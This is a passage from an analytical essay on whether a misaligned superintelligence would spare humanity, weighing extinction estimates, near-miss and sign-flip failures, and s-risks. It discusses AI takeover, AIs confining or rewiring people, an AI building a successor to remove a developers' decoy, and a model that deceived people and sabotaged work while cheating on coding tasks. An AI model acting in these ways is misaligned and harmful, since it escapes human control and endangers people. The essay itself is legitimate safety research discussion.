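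In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, an AI moves everyone into a simulation and leaves them alone. The first person who learned to control the simulation would become its permanent dictator. They want these examples to show that caring about people in the right way is a "small, narrow target". They aren't forecasting any of these outcomes, because they don't expect an AI to care about us even this much.

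They make a similar point about an AI with nearly all of our values. If it lacked only our liking for novelty, it might repeat the same best day forever. So an AI with only some of our values might never look after us, because it could want something for us that we would hate. An AI that had all of our values but gave them little weight would look after us once it had satisfied its stronger preferences.

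The list shows that "free people getting what they want" is ambiguous, but it doesn't show that an AI would choose a reading at random. A model that has learned about kindness from human text knows that people would object to most of these outcomes, and if it cares about their preferences at all, their objections should count. Asking people first, as Christiano suggests, works well for the nematodes but helps less with the wishes, which go wrong because the AI does exactly what people ask.

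How precisely an AI would have to care about us also depends on what outcome we hope for. Many more kinds of care would keep people alive than would give them a wonderful future. Life under the values of the 2020s might be stifling, but most people would prefer it to extinction. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts something in between, in which AIs that slightly favour our welfare let us live well on modest resources but give us no say over the rest of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider that a tragedy on a cosmic scale, but it would be very different from everybody dying.

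All of this assumes that the AI has already taken control. Its motives matter less if it turns down chances to gain power over people. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with alien drives might turn down such chances, but he still thinks relying on this would be extremely dangerous once AIs are smarter than us.

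### Shares and prices

Much of the disagreement is about what it means to care slightly. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, sparing Earth might mean giving up a galaxy, which contains about a hundred billion stars. If the AI compares Earth with everything it could do with those stars, a slight preference for keeping us won't change its decision, even if it will own billions of other galaxies.

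Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which a concern gets a share of whatever a person has, and so gets more as the person becomes richer. He thinks that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. In the earlier allocation formulas, this corresponds to a separate term for living people, which can lead an AI to protect them using few resources. An AI that maximized a single total would keep them only if they were the best use of their atoms.

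People often keep their concern for the weak separate from their other goals. We don't usually decide whether to let a stranger live by asking what else we could do with the materials in his body. A model trained on human writing might learn this habit of thought as well as the sympathy, which would help Christiano's case. But the commenter thought this separation poorly described a generic agent trained by reinforcement learning, and scoring systems often combine several considerations into a single number. Nobody has shown whether a superintelligent AI would keep such concern separate or combine it with its other goals.

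Soares's point about distortion also matters here. In the formulas, a separate term keeps its meaning whatever else the goal contains, but real preferences may affect one another, as when someone who wants to preserve wildlife also hates parasites. An AI with a separate fondness for people and a strong liking for agreement might keep people in existence but alter their minds to make them more agreeable.

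Greenblatt guessed that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people then alive would die, on average, and that there was a 25% chance of extinction. He put the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%, from AIs killing everyone to win or keep power at 5%, and from AIs that actively wanted people dead or changed beyond recognition at 4%. Proxy goals could lead to this last kind of AI because humans are so prominent in training. He counts people as killed if an AI rewires their brains to approve of it.

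At first he thought it about 85% likely that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. But this included motives from trades with others, such as aliens the AI might later meet who might want us preserved. He thought it about 35% likely that an AI would care enough for its own reasons to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on us. So by his estimates an AI probably wouldn't care that much for its own reasons, and much of the reassurance comes from speculative trades that have little to do with training on human data.

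Christiano's argument shows that near-certainty of death is hard to justify. Sparing us would take so little of an AI's resources that pessimists would have to rule out even tiny amounts of the right kind of care, and their arguments about narrow targets are not nearly precise enough to do that. Soares is right that survival doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and that an AI's fondness for humanity could lead it to change everyone beyond recognition. Neither has shown how likely training is to produce a separate concern for actual people.

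### People kept alive in bad conditions

An indifferent AI that killed everyone would at least have no reason to make them suffer for long. An AI whose goal requires people would have a reason to keep them alive, perhaps drugged and confined like the raters in the earlier example.

An AI might also use people because it can't yet replace them. *Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering* (2026) compares this to how we treat animals. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) We keep animals in factory farms because we can't yet make meat cheaply without them, and we breed dogs into painful shapes because they give us company we can't easily get in other ways. An AI barely strong enough to defeat humanity might need people for labour, to study human behaviour, or to satisfy a distorted preference about something like humans. A much stronger AI could build what it wanted from scratch.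 It would also win more quickly, avoiding some of the suffering of a long war. The post concludes that suffering would be worst at a middling level of ability.

This seems plausible for an AI that accepts substitutes. If the goal requires living people, a more capable AI could make things worse by breeding and confining many more of them. The substitutes might also be able to suffer, as the post acknowledges. And a weaker AI is more likely to fail, and a failed attempt might frighten people into taking better precautions.

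Whether any of this amounts to an s-risk depends on how many minds suffer. Eight billion captives would be appalling, but s-risks involve suffering on an astronomical scale. To cause that, an AI would have to aim for ever more raters and keep making them across many star systems. If a short program that always approves counts as a rater, the AI will probably use that because it takes few resources to run, and such a program presumably feels nothing. But if only approval from real minds satisfies the AI's goal, it has to make minds. A better concept of a person could therefore lead the AI to make raters that can suffer.

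### Near misses

Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, uses the term "near miss" for an AI whose goals come out slightly wrong in a way that could be disastrous. An AI that cares about something close to human values might create a great many creatures that we would feel sympathy for, while one that makes only paperclips has little reason to fill the universe with minds.

He gives two examples. In the more realistic one, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly off, so it fills the universe with minds that suffer from depression, anxiety or other illnesses. In the other, which he hopes is unrealistic, an AI has a perfect description of human values, but an error reverses the sign. The AI then tries to make everything people care about as bad as possible, and a more accurate description makes the result worse.

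Errors like this do happen on a small scale. In 2016, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman got an email asking him to change his password, and an aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was real. The man who replied called it "legitimate" when he had meant to type "illegitimate", and hackers got into the account. A reply of gibberish would have been safer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a bug that flipped the sign of the reward during the training of GPT-2, an early language model. Raters had been giving the lowest scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else.

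Tomasik uses a simple calculation to show why rare errors could matter. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Teaching an AI to minimise suffering can then prevent at most that millionth, while an error that reversed the goal could produce nearly the maximum. If the chance of a reversal is greater than about one in a million, teaching the AI this value increases expected suffering. Reversing a goal to maximise something rare, such as happiness, would do little damage by comparison, because there would be little happiness to lose.

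He draws a curve of near-miss risk against the amount of alignment research, like the curve economists use to relate tax revenue to tax rates. With no research, no AI comes close to human values, so the risk is about zero. The risk rises to a peak as research increases, then falls back to zero when the research is perfect. More research could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of the peak we are on.

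Tomasik doesn't conclude that near misses are worse overall. A nearly aligned AI might understand enough to avoid creating the most extreme agony, whereas a paperclip maximiser might simulate creatures in terrible pain if the results were useful. It isn't clear where a goal about approval belongs on his curve. An AI with that goal most resembles the one with the mistaken idea of a happy mind, since it might make huge numbers of minds without caring how they felt. Reversing the goal's sign would give an AI that wanted people to disapprove of it, which would be unpleasant but far from the worst that could happen to us.

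### Staying away from the worst outcomes

Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* recommends keeping AI designs far from any design that would produce a fate worse than death. If V is a complete description of what people value, an AI that maximises V differs from one that minimises it by a single minus sign. Anyone who wanted to extort the AI could also learn from a complete V exactly what to threaten. Threatening to torture people would not work on an AI that was indifferent to them.

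Yudkowsky (2017) explains why a decoy wouldn't protect people for long against an AI whose goal had its sign flipped, so that it sought what it was meant to avoid. Developers could tell the AI that the worst possible thing is a piece of paper with a certain meaningless string on it. If the sign flipped, the AI would cover the universe with these papers, which would be no worse than covering it with paperclips. But before any flip, the AI would realise that anyone's only reason to make such papers was that its goal forbade them, and it could remove that reason by building a successor without the decoy. Yudkowsky prefers not to give an early AI a full description of human values. People who labelled outcomes for it could label death and everything worse than death "bad", so that the AI couldn't learn from the labels which was worse.

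This advice is hard to follow with language models because their training text contains many descriptions of hell, torture and grief, so they learn what people fear most while they are learning what people want. A reader of the Arbital page doubted that any method could teach an AI one without the other. But a model can know what torture is without having a goal that refers to it, so developers can still try to keep the worst outcomes out of its goals.

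Yudkowsky also thinks far fewer goals would lead to such outcomes than to extinction. Most simple goals would kill us as a side effect, while an AI would have to single out very bad states of the world to aim for them. This somewhat supports Byrnes's judgment in *Reward button alignment* that the risk of astronomical suffering from a reward-button AI "seems very low". He doesn't explain that judgment in detail, but a good reason for it is that wanting button presses is so unlike having human values. If that AI's goal were reversed, it would try to prevent button presses, and neither version would have any reason to want people to suffer.

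### Cruelty and by-products

If training gives AIs goals about approval, scores or patterns in text, we have less reason to fear malice from them. Such an AI might do terrible things to people, but hurting them would not be its goal. One of Christiano's readers asked why an AI that picked up a trillionth of human kindness wouldn't also pick up a trillionth of our enjoyment of an enemy's suffering. Christiano agreed that it might have preferences about people that conflicted with ours. But he didn't see how spite would help an AI in training, and he expected that if it learned to make threats, it would use them as a means to something else. The reader suggested that spite might arise if developers trained AIs to compete with each other, or tried to teach them a sense of justice.

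Christiano's answer is about what training rewards, but human text is a more likely source of cruelty because it is full of people who enjoy revenge. When the model in the experiment on coding cheats began to deceive people and sabotage their work, it seemed to take on a recognisably human kind of bad character. If AIs inherit our motives, they could inherit the vindictive ones too, so the human-data objection leaves more room for malice than the pessimists' reply does. People could also introduce cruelty on purpose. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) considers an AI whose builders want to punish a group they regard as sinful.

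But an AI doesn't have to be cruel to cause suffering. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes harm that agents intend from harm they cause while pursuing other large goals. Factory farming is an example of the second, since farmers don't need to dislike chickens to keep them in terrible conditions. An AI that used people as raters, or ran detailed simulations of them to learn what they would approve of, could cause suffering in the same way. Good intentions might not prevent it either. *Suffering focused AI safety* describes an AI that wants to create as much happiness as possible and dislikes suffering. If building faster would let it create far more happiness, it might accept a great deal of suffering and behave as recklessly as an AI that wants paperclips.

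An AI could even cause suffering by adopting our values as they are. In *The moral blind spot in AI governance* (2026), Leighton and Veldran argue that an AI aligned with today's societies could preserve their moral blind spots and make them permanent. If most people care about animals but not enough to give up cheap meat, an AI that learned its values from them might care about animals only that much, and apply the same standard to any new minds it found useful.
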